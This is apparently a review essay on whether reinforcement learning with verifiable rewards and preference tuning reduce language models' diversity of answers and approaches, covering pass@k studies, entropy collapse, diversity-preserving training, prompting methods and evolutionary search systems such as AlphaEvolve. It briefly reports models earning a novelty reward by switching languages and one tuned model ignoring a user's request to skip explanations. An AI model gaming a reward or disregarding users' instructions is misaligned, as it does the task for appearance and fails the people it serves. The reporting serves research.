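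ProRL v2 was one of the twenty models. At its training limit, its gain on physics under the basic split came entirely from finishing more often. When Yang compared only problems that both models finished, a little of the gain came from reliability. This weakens the case that its higher physics score reflects new knowledge, but the comparison does not cover every task that ProRL trained on.

Allowing only eight attempts makes reach easier to find, since a base model with a 5% success rate will fail all eight about two-thirds of the time. Requiring the base model to finish every attempt makes reach harder to find, because it excludes many long problems. All twenty models also started from systems that had already learned to reason at length, so RLVR may have had less to add.

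Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined where in an answer the gain arises. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.00% to 19.32%. They then generated answers with the base model, substituting the trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, alone recovered 35%.

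In an average answer of 6,217 tokens, 4% is still about 250 tokens, each of which can redirect everything that follows. These tokens were not the base model's first choice, but the experiment does not show that it would never choose them. However, sharpening the base model alone, by sampling whole answers in proportion to the fourth power of their probability (a temperature of 0.25 for whole answers), gave no consistent gain on AIME.

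The combined system solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. A system can therefore keep RLVR's better decisions without all the narrowing that comes with them. The method takes a lot of compute because both models must run at every token, and Zhang, Lu and colleagues use it for diagnosis.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, an October 2026 paper, proves that under certain conditions a gain in pass@1 must make some problem harder to solve. The proof uses a simplified model of training. A language model chooses among a fixed set of strategies, which it shares across all problems. It chooses strategy j with probability w_j, and that strategy solves problem x with a fixed probability q_xj. The success rate on problem x is therefore

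p_x = Σ w_j q_xj

Training changes only the probabilities of the strategies, according to

new w_j ∝ old w_j × exp(τ f_j)

where f_j is the strategy's average success over all problems and τ is the amount of training. This "exponential tilt" has the same form as the tuned-model formula, with strategies in place of answers.

The main condition is exclusive specialisation: each strategy is the only one that can solve some of the problems. The strategies' probabilities add up to 1, so making one more likely makes at least one other less likely, and the model then succeeds less often on the problems that only the other strategy can solve. Under this condition, every update that raises pass@1 therefore lowers the success rate on some problem.

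Suppose eight problems can be solved only with strategy A and two only with strategy B, and the right strategy works half the time. Before training, the model tries each strategy equally often. After training, it tries A 99% of the time. Its success rate per attempt rises from 0.25 to 0.495 on the eight A problems and falls from 0.25 to 0.005 on the two B problems.

| Attempts | 50/50 mix | 99/1 mix |
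|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The original mix overtakes the trained model at the sixth attempt. At 100 attempts, the trained model still solves nearly all the A problems but has only a 39% chance of solving each B problem. At 1,000 attempts the difference has almost disappeared, because B is 50 times rarer after training but still occurs.

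The loss can also be small. A 90/10 mix would have a pass@1 of 0.37 and a pass@100 of 0.999, so it would keep most of the gain and lose almost nothing within 100 attempts. The theorem shows that some problem must become harder, but how much this matters depends on how far training goes and how many attempts a user can make.

Liu needs a second condition, called fine coverage, for the base model to overtake as it does in this example. Fine coverage holds when the base model's hardest problems depend entirely on strategies whose average success is below the base model's pass@1. The B problems meet this condition because they tie for hardest at the start and strategy B's average success is 0.1, below the initial pass@1 of 0.25. The base model overtook in all 400 cases with fine coverage that Liu simulated.

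The conclusions fail in several cases:

- One strategy may be at least as good as every other on every problem. If A also solved the two B problems 60% of the time, moving towards A would help on all ten.
- A near-generalist may replace specialists without loss. In one of Liu's examples, three strategies are each best at one of three problems, but the third also solves the other two 96% of the time. Shifting probability to it in the right proportions raises the average without lowering success on any problem.
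- Fine coverage may not hold. If a generally successful strategy can also solve the hardest problems, some other problem becomes harder, but the base model need not overtake. It did so in none of Liu's 400 simulations of this kind.

The theorem also doesn't cover strategies absent from the base model. The tilt multiplies existing probabilities, so it can't make a strategy possible if its initial probability is zero. Liu's statement that reinforcement cannot widen the range of solvable problems therefore holds within a mathematical model that excludes inventing new strategies.

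A further assumption is that training never makes a strategy work better. Yang's reliability gains suggest that real training does. Suppose that, in the ten-move proof described earlier, the base model gets each move right only 10% of the time. It completes the proof about once in ten billion attempts. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate for each move to 90%, the model completes the proof 35% of the time. The base model could already make every move, but no practical number of attempts would have produced the proof. Because problems share parameters, training on some problems can improve skills that are useful for others, though it can also crowd out a rare approach.

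### Entropy and performance

Loss of variety may also limit how long training remains useful. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that RLVR runs without special measures to preserve entropy follow the equation

R = −a e^H + b

where R is performance, H is the entropy of the model's choices, and a and b are constants. Since e^H is the effective number of choices, performance rises in a straight line as that number falls. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.8, a model with two effective choices scores 0.4. When it has only one left, entropy is zero and the score reaches its ceiling of b − a, or 0.6.

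Most of this exchange of entropy for performance happens early in training. The *Entropy Mechanism* experiments covered eleven open models from four families, trained without a KL penalty. After the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual performance gain. Entropy falls because of feedback. When a model is already confident in a token that belongs to a successful answer, the update makes it more confident. Confidence and advantage were positively correlated during most of the training, so entropy kept falling.

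The equation describes these runs but does not prove that learning must use up variety. Liu derives a more general version, which includes the exponential law of Cui and colleagues as one case. In Liu's version, the effective number of choices has an exponent that depends on how many strategies are nearly as good as the best one.

Token entropy can also be a misleading measure of how varied a model's strategies are. In one of Liu's simulations, strategy entropy fell from 2.77 to 2.14 while token entropy rose from 6.85 to 7.27. *The Invisible Leash* found a similar pattern in some real models, whose choice of tokens became less certain while their final answers became more alike. Keeping token entropy high during training may therefore preserve varied wording without preserving different approaches.

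Lower entropy can also make a model's confidence less informative. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models with more severe entropy collapse had a larger mismatch between confidence and accuracy.

### Remedies inside training

The most direct remedy is to slow the fall in entropy. Cui and colleagues limit how far an update can change the tokens where confidence and advantage rise together most strongly, since these tokens cause most of the fall. verl's *Recipe*, a guide to running their method, reports average gains over GRPO of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter model. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) instead adds an entropy bonus to the advantage, because uncertain tokens often mark turning points in the reasoning. Gains in average accuracy do not show that a model has kept its rare approaches.

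Other researchers train on pass@k itself. The benefit of a small increase in a problem's success rate p is the slope of the pass@k formula:

k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

With k = 8, the slope of pass@k is 7.5 for a problem solved 1% of the time and 0.06 for one solved half the time, so training gives the harder problem about 120 times the weight. Chen, Zheng and colleagues use a related method that estimates how much each problem can still add to the solvable set and directs updates accordingly. It improved average pass@k over a wide range of k. But extra weight doesn't help if the group of sampled answers contains no correct one, because there is no success to multiply.

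Zhou's remedy protects rare successes from updates made on other problems. Before training on a problem, it draws eight answers from the unchanged base model. If at least one is right, training proceeds as usual. Otherwise, a KL penalty keeps the model close to the base model on that problem. This raised average pass@1 to 29.0% and pass@256 to 73.0%, both above ordinary GRPO, and reduced the losses among boundary problems from 654 to 91. Stopping a GRPO run after 300 of its 1,000 steps kept the same pass@1 and raised pass@256 from 68.4% to 70.2%. That comparison used only one run, but it suggests that some of the loss in pass@256 comes from training too long.

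Distribution matching is meant to keep a model producing several successful answers. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compute a target for each group of sampled answers. Each answer's share of the target depends only on its reward, so two equally good answers get equal shares even if the model strongly prefers one. They then add a term to GRPO that moves the model's relative preferences towards this target. On a set of hard optimisation problems, such as finding short routes, the average quality score rose from 40.1% to 43.9%. The target covers only answers already in the group, so the method can preserve a second solution but can't find one the model hasn't sampled.

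*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each answer's reward by the fraction of answers in its group that reach the same outcome. Suppose six of eight answers reach outcome A, two reach outcome B, and each earns a reward of 1. After the division, each A answer has a reward of 1.33 and each B answer has 4, so both outcomes have a total reward of 8. In a simulated grid with four equally good regions, GRPO settled on one region, while the corrected version covered all four. The method needs a rule for deciding when two answers count as the same outcome, which is easy for positions on a grid but much harder for the ideas behind two proofs.

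Preserving variety before RLVR begins may also help. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, found that pass@k often fell during the earlier stage of training on worked examples. Averaging the parameters of an early and a late version of the model recovered almost all of the lost pass@k and also improved pass@1. Reinforcement learning from the averaged model then reached better results with less data. They also proved, for a simple case with several equally good options and one bad one, that reinforcement learning does not restore variety the model has already lost, with or without a KL penalty.

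None of these methods supplies a solution that the model never samples. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sampled each problem 256 times to find those near the limit of the model's ability, then gave the model a stronger model's worked solutions to 20 of them. They then applied RLVR to problems of suitable difficulty, and ran this cycle three times. Across five models and three problem sets, their method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5.

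The base models had left 538 model-problem pairs unsolved within 256 attempts, and 226 of these became solvable after training. The trained models left 350 pairs unsolved, which implies that they failed on 38 pairs the base models had solved. This is a real expansion by the pass@k measure, but the main comparison has no model that received the teacher's solutions without the reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from it how much the reinforcement learning added.

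Results for ordinary RLVR also varied widely around the average. It raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7% and lowered Llama 3.1 8B's on MATH500 from 73.6% to 55.4%. Answers that were cut off or in the wrong format may explain part of this variation. One reasoning model in the study solved only 15.2% of MATH500 on its first attempt, whereas the five main base models in Yang's study, which also reason at length, were right on 85% to 91% of the answers they finished.

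### An experiment that would show new reach

A convincing test would need far more attempts from the base model than most of these studies used. If a model fails n times in a row, success rates up to about 3/n remain plausible at 95% confidence. The true rate could still be 1.2% after 256 failures, but is unlikely to exceed 0.003% after 100,000.

Researchers could collect problems with checkers that are hard to satisfy by guessing, such as formal proofs, and keep those that the base model fails in 100,000 attempts, each with enough tokens to finish. They would then train the base model by RLVR on other problems, without a teacher's solutions, and draw fresh answers from the base and trained models. The base model's fresh answers would show how many of the problems can be solved on a second run by luck alone. They should also count problems that only the base model solves, as Yang did.

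Reading the new solutions would help distinguish a new approach from better execution. For each important step, researchers could give the base model everything before that step and measure how often it takes the step itself. If a route needs three steps that each appear 1% of the time, its probability is about one in a million, which researchers could estimate with a few thousand samples per step. If every step is common, RLVR has made a long combination reliable. If the base model almost never takes one of the steps, the training has probably added an approach rather than only making familiar ones more likely.

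A small model trained from scratch would allow a stricter test. Researchers could remove every example of a known technique from the training text, then see whether the model rediscovers the technique during reinforcement learning, from rewards alone.

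## Whether sampling, prompting and diversity-aware training bring the variety back

When a tuned model stops giving an answer, it may be unable to produce that answer, or it may produce it only rarely. The difference matters because a user can find a rare answer by drawing more samples. In creative writing, much of the variety that seems lost is still there but rare, and better prompts and training recover a good part of it. There is much less evidence about unusual approaches to scientific problems.

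### Plain repeated sampling

*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026) uses 1.13 million poems to study how much a model can produce beyond its usual answers. Each of 19 models wrote a prompt for every combination of 15 poetic forms and 248 topics, giving 70,680 prompts. Sixteen open-weight models then each wrote a poem for every prompt.

The poems were very repetitive. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and the Ministral 3 models began 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". The most common 1% of a model's rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of all occurrences, though each model used between 9,817 and 20,077 different pairs. Matthews and Hamilton call this laziness, because the models have a large stock of rhymes but seldom use most of it.

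In a collection of 1,442 published human poems, the top 1% of rhyme pairs made up only 12% of occurrences. This comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the top 1% share tends to grow with sample size. Suppose half of a poet's rhymes come from 100 favourite pairs and half from 10,000 rarer ones. In a sample of a million rhymes, the top 1% is the 100 favourites, which make up about 50% of occurrences. In a sample of 1,000 rhymes, only about 590 different pairs appear, so the top 1% is six pairs, which make up about 6%. A fairer test would draw 1,442 poems from each model. The human collection also has a different mix of forms and topics and combines the work of many poets.

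The long tail of rhymes came from tens of thousands of different prompts, so it does not show what repeated sampling from one prompt would find. Matthews and Hamilton kept the sampling settings fixed and did not judge the poems' quality. Some of the rarest words were mistakes, such as "dimened" and "unrelentless". A rare rhyme also changes only the wording, and the poem may still have the usual theme and images.

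A user who draws many answers must still decide which ones to read. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) tests a method that draws a large pool of answers and selects a small, varied subset. On samples of web text, no competing method beat the main version of this method on both quality and variety. However, the paper measures quality by the model's own log-probability, which rates an unusual answer as poor even if it is right. Selection also cannot add an approach that is missing from the pool.

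### The limits of temperature

In principle, a high enough temperature could reverse some kinds of narrowing. If tuning has raised the probability of every answer to the fifth power, as in the earlier example of typicality bias, sampling whole answers at a temperature of 5 would restore the original distribution. But sampling programs apply temperature to one token at a time, which also makes thousands of nonsensical tokens more likely.

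Suppose that at one step a model gives the most likely token a probability of 99% and a good alternative 0.9%. The remaining 0.1% is spread evenly over 100,000 nonsense tokens.

| Temperature | Favourite | Good alternative | All nonsense tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 1.2 | 96% | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| 1.5 | 66% | 2.9% | 31% |
| 2 | 9% | 0.9% | 90% |

At best, the good alternative becomes about three times as likely. If every step of a 200-token answer looked like this, the chance of finishing without any nonsense would fall from 82% at a temperature of 1 to about 1.5% at 1.2. Cutting off improbable tokens removes the nonsense, but it can also remove the alternative. One common rule keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a set share of the probability, such as 95%. Here the most likely token reaches that share alone, so the rule removes the alternative too.

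Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, asked Llama 3.1 8B for a random person's name, city and occupation, and more than 10% of the people were called Astrid. Changing the temperature did not solve this, because quality fell sharply. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B returned very few places when asked repeatedly for a single flight destination, at temperatures of both 0.2 and 1. When asked once for a whole distribution, it returned 34 or 35 destinations. The model could therefore name many places that it almost never offered when asked for one at a time, although the comparison does not show that travellers would choose those destinations in the stated proportions.

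### Verbalized Sampling

Zhang, Yu and colleagues turned such requests into a general method called Verbalized Sampling. They prompt the model for five responses to a query, each with a numerical probability, and instruct it to sample them at random from the full distribution. In a variant, they request only responses with a probability below 0.10.

"Verbalized Sampling" argues that asking a model for several answers with their probabilities increases variety because different prompts have different typical answers. If the prompt asks for one joke about coffee, the most typical response is a familiar joke. If it asks for five, the most typical response is a list of different jokes, because people rarely repeat a joke in a list. Asking for probabilities also prompts the model to describe a distribution, which lets it use what it learned in pretraining about how common each answer is.

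In one test, direct requests to name a US state produced California 95% of the time and Texas most of the rest. Under the new prompt, Claude 4 Sonnet stated probabilities that, averaged over ten trials, were close to the frequencies of the state names in a large collection of training text (KL divergence 0.12).

Zhang, Yu and colleagues compared several prompts on creative writing, drawing 30 responses per topic with each. The table shows each prompt's diversity score, averaged over models. The score is 100 × (1 − average embedding similarity).

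| | One at a time | Plain list | Verbalized Sampling | Reasoning first, then Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 25.8 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 | 38.2 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 62.9 |

The standard prompt raised diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level of direct requests. Asking for a plain list without probabilities achieved 59% of that gain for stories, 66% for poems and 89% for jokes.

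Human raters also saw more variety, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Ratings for jokes rose from 1.83 with direct requests to 2.93 with a plain list and 3.01 with Verbalized Sampling. For stories, the plain list scored barely higher than direct requests (2.76 against 2.74), although its embedding score was a third higher. Verbalized Sampling reached 3.06. Some of the differences were in the plot. Direct requests for a story beginning "Without a goodbye" kept producing stories about a woman named Elara who had left her partner. Verbalized Sampling produced stories about a friend's farewell email, the death of the last star and a DJ who collapsed mid-song.

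The extra variety came with slightly lower quality. When another language model scored the poems, the standard prompt lowered scores from the 60s by about 4 points for two smaller models and 3 points for two larger ones. When the prompt asked for reasoning first, the smaller models' scores stayed almost the same and the larger models' scores rose slightly. Quality also fell when a single prompt asked for too many responses.

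The Tülu 3 models provide the best evidence that tuning made some answers rare rather than erasing them. The base model's poems had a diversity score of 45.4. After preference fine-tuning, direct requests kept 23.8% of that diversity, while Verbalized Sampling kept 66.8%. Verbalized Sampling involved no further training, so the tuned model must still have been able to produce the additional poems. However, the score does not measure whether these were the kinds of poems the base model would have written, or whether they were the best of the lost ones.

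It is unclear how well this carries over to research. Five jokes fit into one response, but five detailed research plans would each get less space, and the model might adjust later plans to sound different from earlier ones. The model also generates the stated probabilities as text, so they may not match how often it would give each answer. And if training has weakened a model's ability to work out what an unpopular view implies, as in Dierking and colleagues' experiments, asking for unlikely answers may not bring that view back.

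### Training on answers that are both good and different

Training for diversity changes what the model does by default, so users don't need a special prompt. Diverse Preference Optimization, the method of Lanchantin and colleagues, keeps the usual training objective but selects different pairs of answers to compare:

1. The model writes a pool of answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
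2. Answers close to the highest score form one group, and answers close to the lowest score form another.
3. The preferred answer, c, is the most unusual one in the high-scoring group. The rejected answer, r, is the most common one in the low-scoring group.
4. Training minimises the standard loss of direct preference optimisation on that pair:

loss = −log σ(β log [q(c) / p(c)] − β log [q(r) / p(r)])

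Here p is the starting model, q is the model in training and σ(x) is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The loss falls as q makes c more likely and r less likely than they were under p. Developers can trade some quality for variety by adjusting a threshold, which sets how far below the best score an answer can be and still count as good.

The researchers generated 10,000 descriptions of invented people and measured the number of different names, cities and occupations as a share of the valid outputs. The average share was 24% for the original Llama model, 9% after ordinary preference training on freshly sampled answers, and 54% after the new method, at about the same quality score. The average for GPT-4o was 1%.

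A list of unusual names is a shallow kind of variety, and the gains shrank when the task was to produce full stories. When models proposed five keywords for a story, one setting of the new method produced keywords that were 74.6% more diverse than those from ordinary preference training, but 6.4% worse in quality. An unmodified Llama model then wrote full stories from both sets of keywords. The stories based on the new method's keywords contained only 15% more distinct words than the others, and their quality score was about 2% lower.

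Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, try to reward differences in meaning directly. Their method, DARLING, is a version of GRPO in which a classifier decides whether two answers to a prompt are equivalent. Each answer's reward is

quality × share of the other answers that differ from it

Suppose a model writes four jokes that each score 0.9 for quality, and two of them use the same pun. The reward multiplies each joke's quality score by the fraction of the other three jokes that it differs from. The two jokes that share a pun each differ from two of the other three, so each gets a reward of 0.6, while the other two jokes keep the full 0.9. The group's average is 0.75, so training makes the repeated pun less likely even though it is just as funny. An answer with a quality score of zero gets no reward, however different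 it is.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 user prompts. On NoveltyBench, the original model averaged 5.28 distinct answers out of ten. Ordinary GRPO lowered this to 2.08 and Diverse Preference Optimization lowered it to 4.34, while DARLING raised it to 5.49. DARLING also had the best quality, with a win rate of 55.2% on a standard test of chatbot answers, against 48.7% for GRPO. The diversity result is weaker evidence than the scores suggest, because the researchers trained their classifier on the same human labels as the one that scores NoveltyBench, so DARLING's training rewarded nearly the same thing the benchmark measures.

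One example from Li, Zhang and colleagues also shows how a diversity score can hide a loss. A user asked for a single place to buy a leather wallet, without the reasoning. Before training, Llama 3.3 70B answered "Amazon" four times. Afterwards it named Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with a long explanation despite the user's request. Li, Zhang and colleagues count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully different because their explanations differ, even though both give the user the same suggestion.

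Competition mathematics gives better evidence, because a program checks the answers. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base, averaged over four competitions.

| | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.3% | 50.2% |
| GRPO | 23.4% | 53.4% |
| GRPO with a reward for unusual wording | 22.5% | 54.5% |
| DARLING | 26.9% | 61.0% |

DARLING's extra variety led to correct answers that the other models missed. Rewarding unusual wording helped much less, because models earned the reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was, without finding new solutions.

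DARLING shares a limit with the training methods described earlier: it cannot reward an approach that the model never samples.

### Changing weights without retraining

*CreativityNeuro* (Schapiro, Park and colleagues, 2026) changes a model's weights without training examples. The method gives the model short creative instructions, such as "Surprise me", and uncreative ones, such as "Be precise". For each set, it estimates each weight's importance by multiplying the weight's size by the strength of the signal it receives. It then amplifies the weights that rank highly for the creative instructions but not for the uncreative ones.

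Human raters compared the results on tasks such as finding new uses for a common object. Across six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, they scored the changed versions about 0.4 standard deviations higher for originality and surprise, but lower for usefulness. One of the top-rated suggestions was to hollow out a book and turn it into a giant marimba. The average similarity between answers from the same model fell by only 2.4% on the object task and 5.5% on a task of inventing game show challenges.

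The change also lowered accuracy on a test of factual knowledge by 3.1 percentage points. When the researchers tried to leave the weights used for factual questions alone, accuracy fell slightly further. They conclude that these models use overlapping weights for inventing and for recalling facts, although their simple way of measuring each weight's importance may also explain the result. The method makes individual answers stranger more than it widens the range of answers, and strange answers are useful for research only if they work.

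### Using several models or agents

Pooling answers from different models protects against choosing the wrong one. Suppose one model finds an approach once in 1,000 attempts and another once in a million, and the user doesn't know which is which. Splitting 1,000 attempts evenly between them gives a 39% chance of finding the approach, while picking one model at random gives 32% on average. But if both models find it once in a million attempts, the chance is 0.1% however the user divides the attempts. The similarities between models described earlier suggest that they miss many of the same approaches.

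In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model converse for up to 1,000 rounds with no topic, task or outside information. The models tested included recent ones such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The conversations kept adding new words, but their meaning soon stopped moving further from where it began. Reddit discussions between people, matched for topic and length, covered a wider range.

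The researchers then tried 13 kinds of changes, including mixing model families, assigning different personas and adding random material, but none reliably produced a wider range of coherent ideas. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased one model's vocabulary about 36-fold, but the distance its conversations moved in meaning fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Training for diversity made separate conversations differ more, but only because each had degenerated into repeating its own nonsense.

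A single model that kept reading its own output levelled off similarly, so conversation between models is not the only cause. Kong and colleagues suggest that models keep returning to whatever already dominates their context. However, their experiment is a harsh test because most conditions had only three runs per model, which makes moderate improvements hard to detect. The conversations also had no purpose that required new ideas, whereas a research team would have a question to answer and new results to discuss.

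Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, gave their agents a task closer to research. Each group discussed one of 20 machine-learning topics and wrote a proposal. The researchers ran 50 separate sessions per topic for each way of organising the group. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which uses embedding similarities to estimate the effective number of different proposals. The score matched experts' judgements of which set of proposals was more diverse in 87% of comparisons.

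Adding agents raised the average score only slightly, from 3.09 with three agents to 3.32 with seven. How the agents worked together had a larger effect. Groups playing junior researchers scored 8.08, while groups playing experts from different fields scored 4.65. In neuroscience, the experts kept combining multi-scale models, synaptic plasticity and clinical uses. The juniors proposed different research directions, including memory replay, attention and alternatives to a standard training algorithm.

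Chen, Tong and colleagues blame a mixture of expertise and hierarchy, but their results only partly support this. Groups with a senior leader scored 6.93, the second highest of the five arrangements. Agents in those groups were deferential, though. In about 61% of sessions, someone opened by agreeing with or building on an earlier speaker, and agents very rarely disagreed openly. Having agents write down ideas before seeing anyone else's made the start of the discussion more varied, and dividing them into subgroups kept more criticism going later.

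The juniors' proposals were more varied as a set than those from groups of mixed seniority, but a language model rated them less novel, at 6.48 out of 10 compared with 7.92. It rated the juniors' proposals the most workable, at 7.95. A laboratory might prefer the juniors' proposals if it can test many cheaply, or the mixed groups' if it can pursue only one.

Differences between models may matter more over time, when new models learn from the output of older ones. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed training set among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models and retrained them ten times on their combined output. A single model predicted human text best at first but deteriorated quickly, and the group of four did best over the ten rounds as a whole. This supports the idea that models with different training data can limit one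 another's errors. However, the study concerns model collapse, and it measures how well the models predict encyclopedia text, not how many ideas they produce.

### A test of whether useful answers come back

None of these experiments directly measures whether a method recovers approaches that are rare, correct and important. Researchers could test this with problems that have a known but unusual solution, such as a proof that borrows a technique from another field. They would estimate how often the base model and the tuned model propose that approach when asked directly. They would then run every method with the same budget, without naming the approach in the prompt, and count how often the approach appears. Judges who did not know which method produced each answer would decide whether it used the approach or only used similar wording.

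The result should be a cost. If generating an answer costs g, checking it costs c, and a share p of the answers contain the approach, then the average cost of one recovery is

(g + c) / p

Suppose an answer costs one cent to generate, and a method raises p from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. If an automatic checker costs almost nothing to run, the cost per recovery falls from $100 to $10. If an expert must check each answer at a cost of $20, the cost per recovery falls from about $200,000 to about $20,000, which may still be too much.

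The test should also include unusual approaches that look plausible but are known to fail. A method has recovered something useful if it mainly brings back the good approaches, but if it makes both kinds more common at the same rate, it has only made the model less predictable. If the base model proposes an approach once in 1,000 attempts and no method brings it back within 100,000, that approach is effectively lost for most problems that lack a quick way to check answers.

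## Whether search with an automatic checker makes discoveries from narrow proposals

A search loop can also reach an approach that a model almost never proposes, because the model can work towards it over several answers. The loop keeps partial successes and puts them into later prompts, so the model starts from something better than its usual first attempt. Such loops have improved many known results on problems that people have already stated and programs can check. Systems that combine a model with a checker also made major discoveries in 2026. Without a checker or a goal, models have so far produced less variety than people.

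### How a search loop works

A person first writes a starting program and a checker that can score any program the model proposes. The loop then repeats four steps:

1. It selects one or more earlier programs from an archive and puts them in a prompt, usually with their scores.
2. The model proposes a changed version.
3. A computer runs the new program, and the checker scores the result.
4. The loop adds the program to the archive if it is good enough or different enough, then returns to the first step.

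According to *DeltaEvolve* (2026), this method suits problems whose solutions are hard to produce directly but easy for a computer to evaluate.

The archive lets the search reach some answers that the model would very rarely produce in one attempt. Suppose a good program differs from the starting one in five ways, and the model makes each useful change in one attempt out of 100. The chance that it makes all five in one answer is one in ten billion. If each change raises the score by itself, the loop can collect them one at a time, in about 500 attempts.

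This saving depends on the score rising at every step. If two of the five changes help only in combination, finding that pair takes about 10,000 attempts. If a necessary change lowers the score at first, a loop that keeps only the best programs will discard it. Similarly, the goal-directed robots in Lehman and Stanley's maze stayed in the dead ends.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) searched for large cap sets. A point is a list of digits, each 0, 1 or 2. Three points form a line if their digits are all equal or all different in every position, and a cap set is a collection of points that contains no line. The model wrote a short function that ranked the points, and a fixed program added them in that order, skipping any that would complete a line. For lists of eight digits, the largest previously known cap set had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512.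 Such a set has about 131,000 pairs, and each pair forms a line with only one other point, so a computer can check it almost instantly. *MadEvolve* (2026) calls FunSearch's result perhaps the first time a language model contributed to solving an open mathematical problem.

AlphaEvolve (2025), its successor, changes whole programs in several programming languages instead of one short function. One of its best-known results is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The usual method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices uses eight multiplications of numbers, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve started from a standard optimisation program that searches for such schemes. The model kept rewriting this program, and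 each version's score depended on how few multiplications its schemes needed.

The saving is about 2%. Applying the scheme repeatedly to large n×n matrices makes the number of multiplications grow as n^2.79 instead of n^2.81, and mathematicians already had methods with lower exponents. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that OpenAI proved in November 2026 that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4. AlphaEvolve's score could rank particular schemes, but showing that no scheme can beat a given exponent requires a proof.

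AlphaEvolve's gains overall have also been mostly small. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried it on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano said that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. The achievement is the range of the results, since no single expert covers all those areas.

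### Keeping the candidates different

If a loop always prompts the model with the highest-scoring programs, the archive can fill with variations on one early success. *BayesEvolve* (2026) warns that archive-guided search may concentrate too heavily on programs that score well early. A narrow model makes this worse because its changes to similar programs are likely to be similar.

AlphaEvolve combines two methods to keep its programs varied, according to *AgentDiscover* (2026). An island model keeps several populations apart and only occasionally copies programs between them, so an early leader in one population cannot immediately take over the others. MAP-Elites sorts programs by type and keeps the best of each type. Suppose the types are fast and slow, and two slow programs score 90 and 88 while the best fast program scores 60. An archive that kept only the top two scores would discard the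 fast program, but MAP-Elites keeps it, so the model can still build on it later.

*The Little Scientist* (2026) calls parallel populations a brute-force strategy for diversity. A single score shows how good a program is but not what to try next, so the search loop develops many lines of programs in parallel.

Evidence on how much these devices matter is mixed. *SeaEvo* (2026) added plain-language descriptions of strategies to existing loops, so that the archive tracked ideas as well as code and scores. Results on four computer-systems tasks improved by an average of 20.6%, and the gains were largest on open-ended tasks with clearly different families of strategies. This supports the earlier point that varied wording, or in this case varied code, is a poor substitute for varied approaches.

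*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) used a single script that makes one model call per round, with no islands and no evolutionary archive. The script broke ten records on Packomania, a website that lists the best known circle packings, for $28. However, the starting program already tried many different initial layouts, so much of the variety could have come from the numerical search while the model improved the search method. AlphaEvolve tackled different problems, so this result does not show how much it would lose without its islands or its archive by type.

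Other successors have reproduced much of AlphaEvolve's performance with open tools. CodeEvolve, an open-source system that uses both islands and MAP-Elites, matched or beat AlphaEvolve on five of nine problems, according to *The Little Scientist*. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used a version of OpenEvolve, another open-source system, to fill a grid with as many 1s as possible while avoiding a forbidden block. For example, if no two rows and two columns may have 1s at all four crossings, a 3×3 grid can hold at most six 1s. The maximum for larger grids is often unknown, but a program can easily check any proposed grid.

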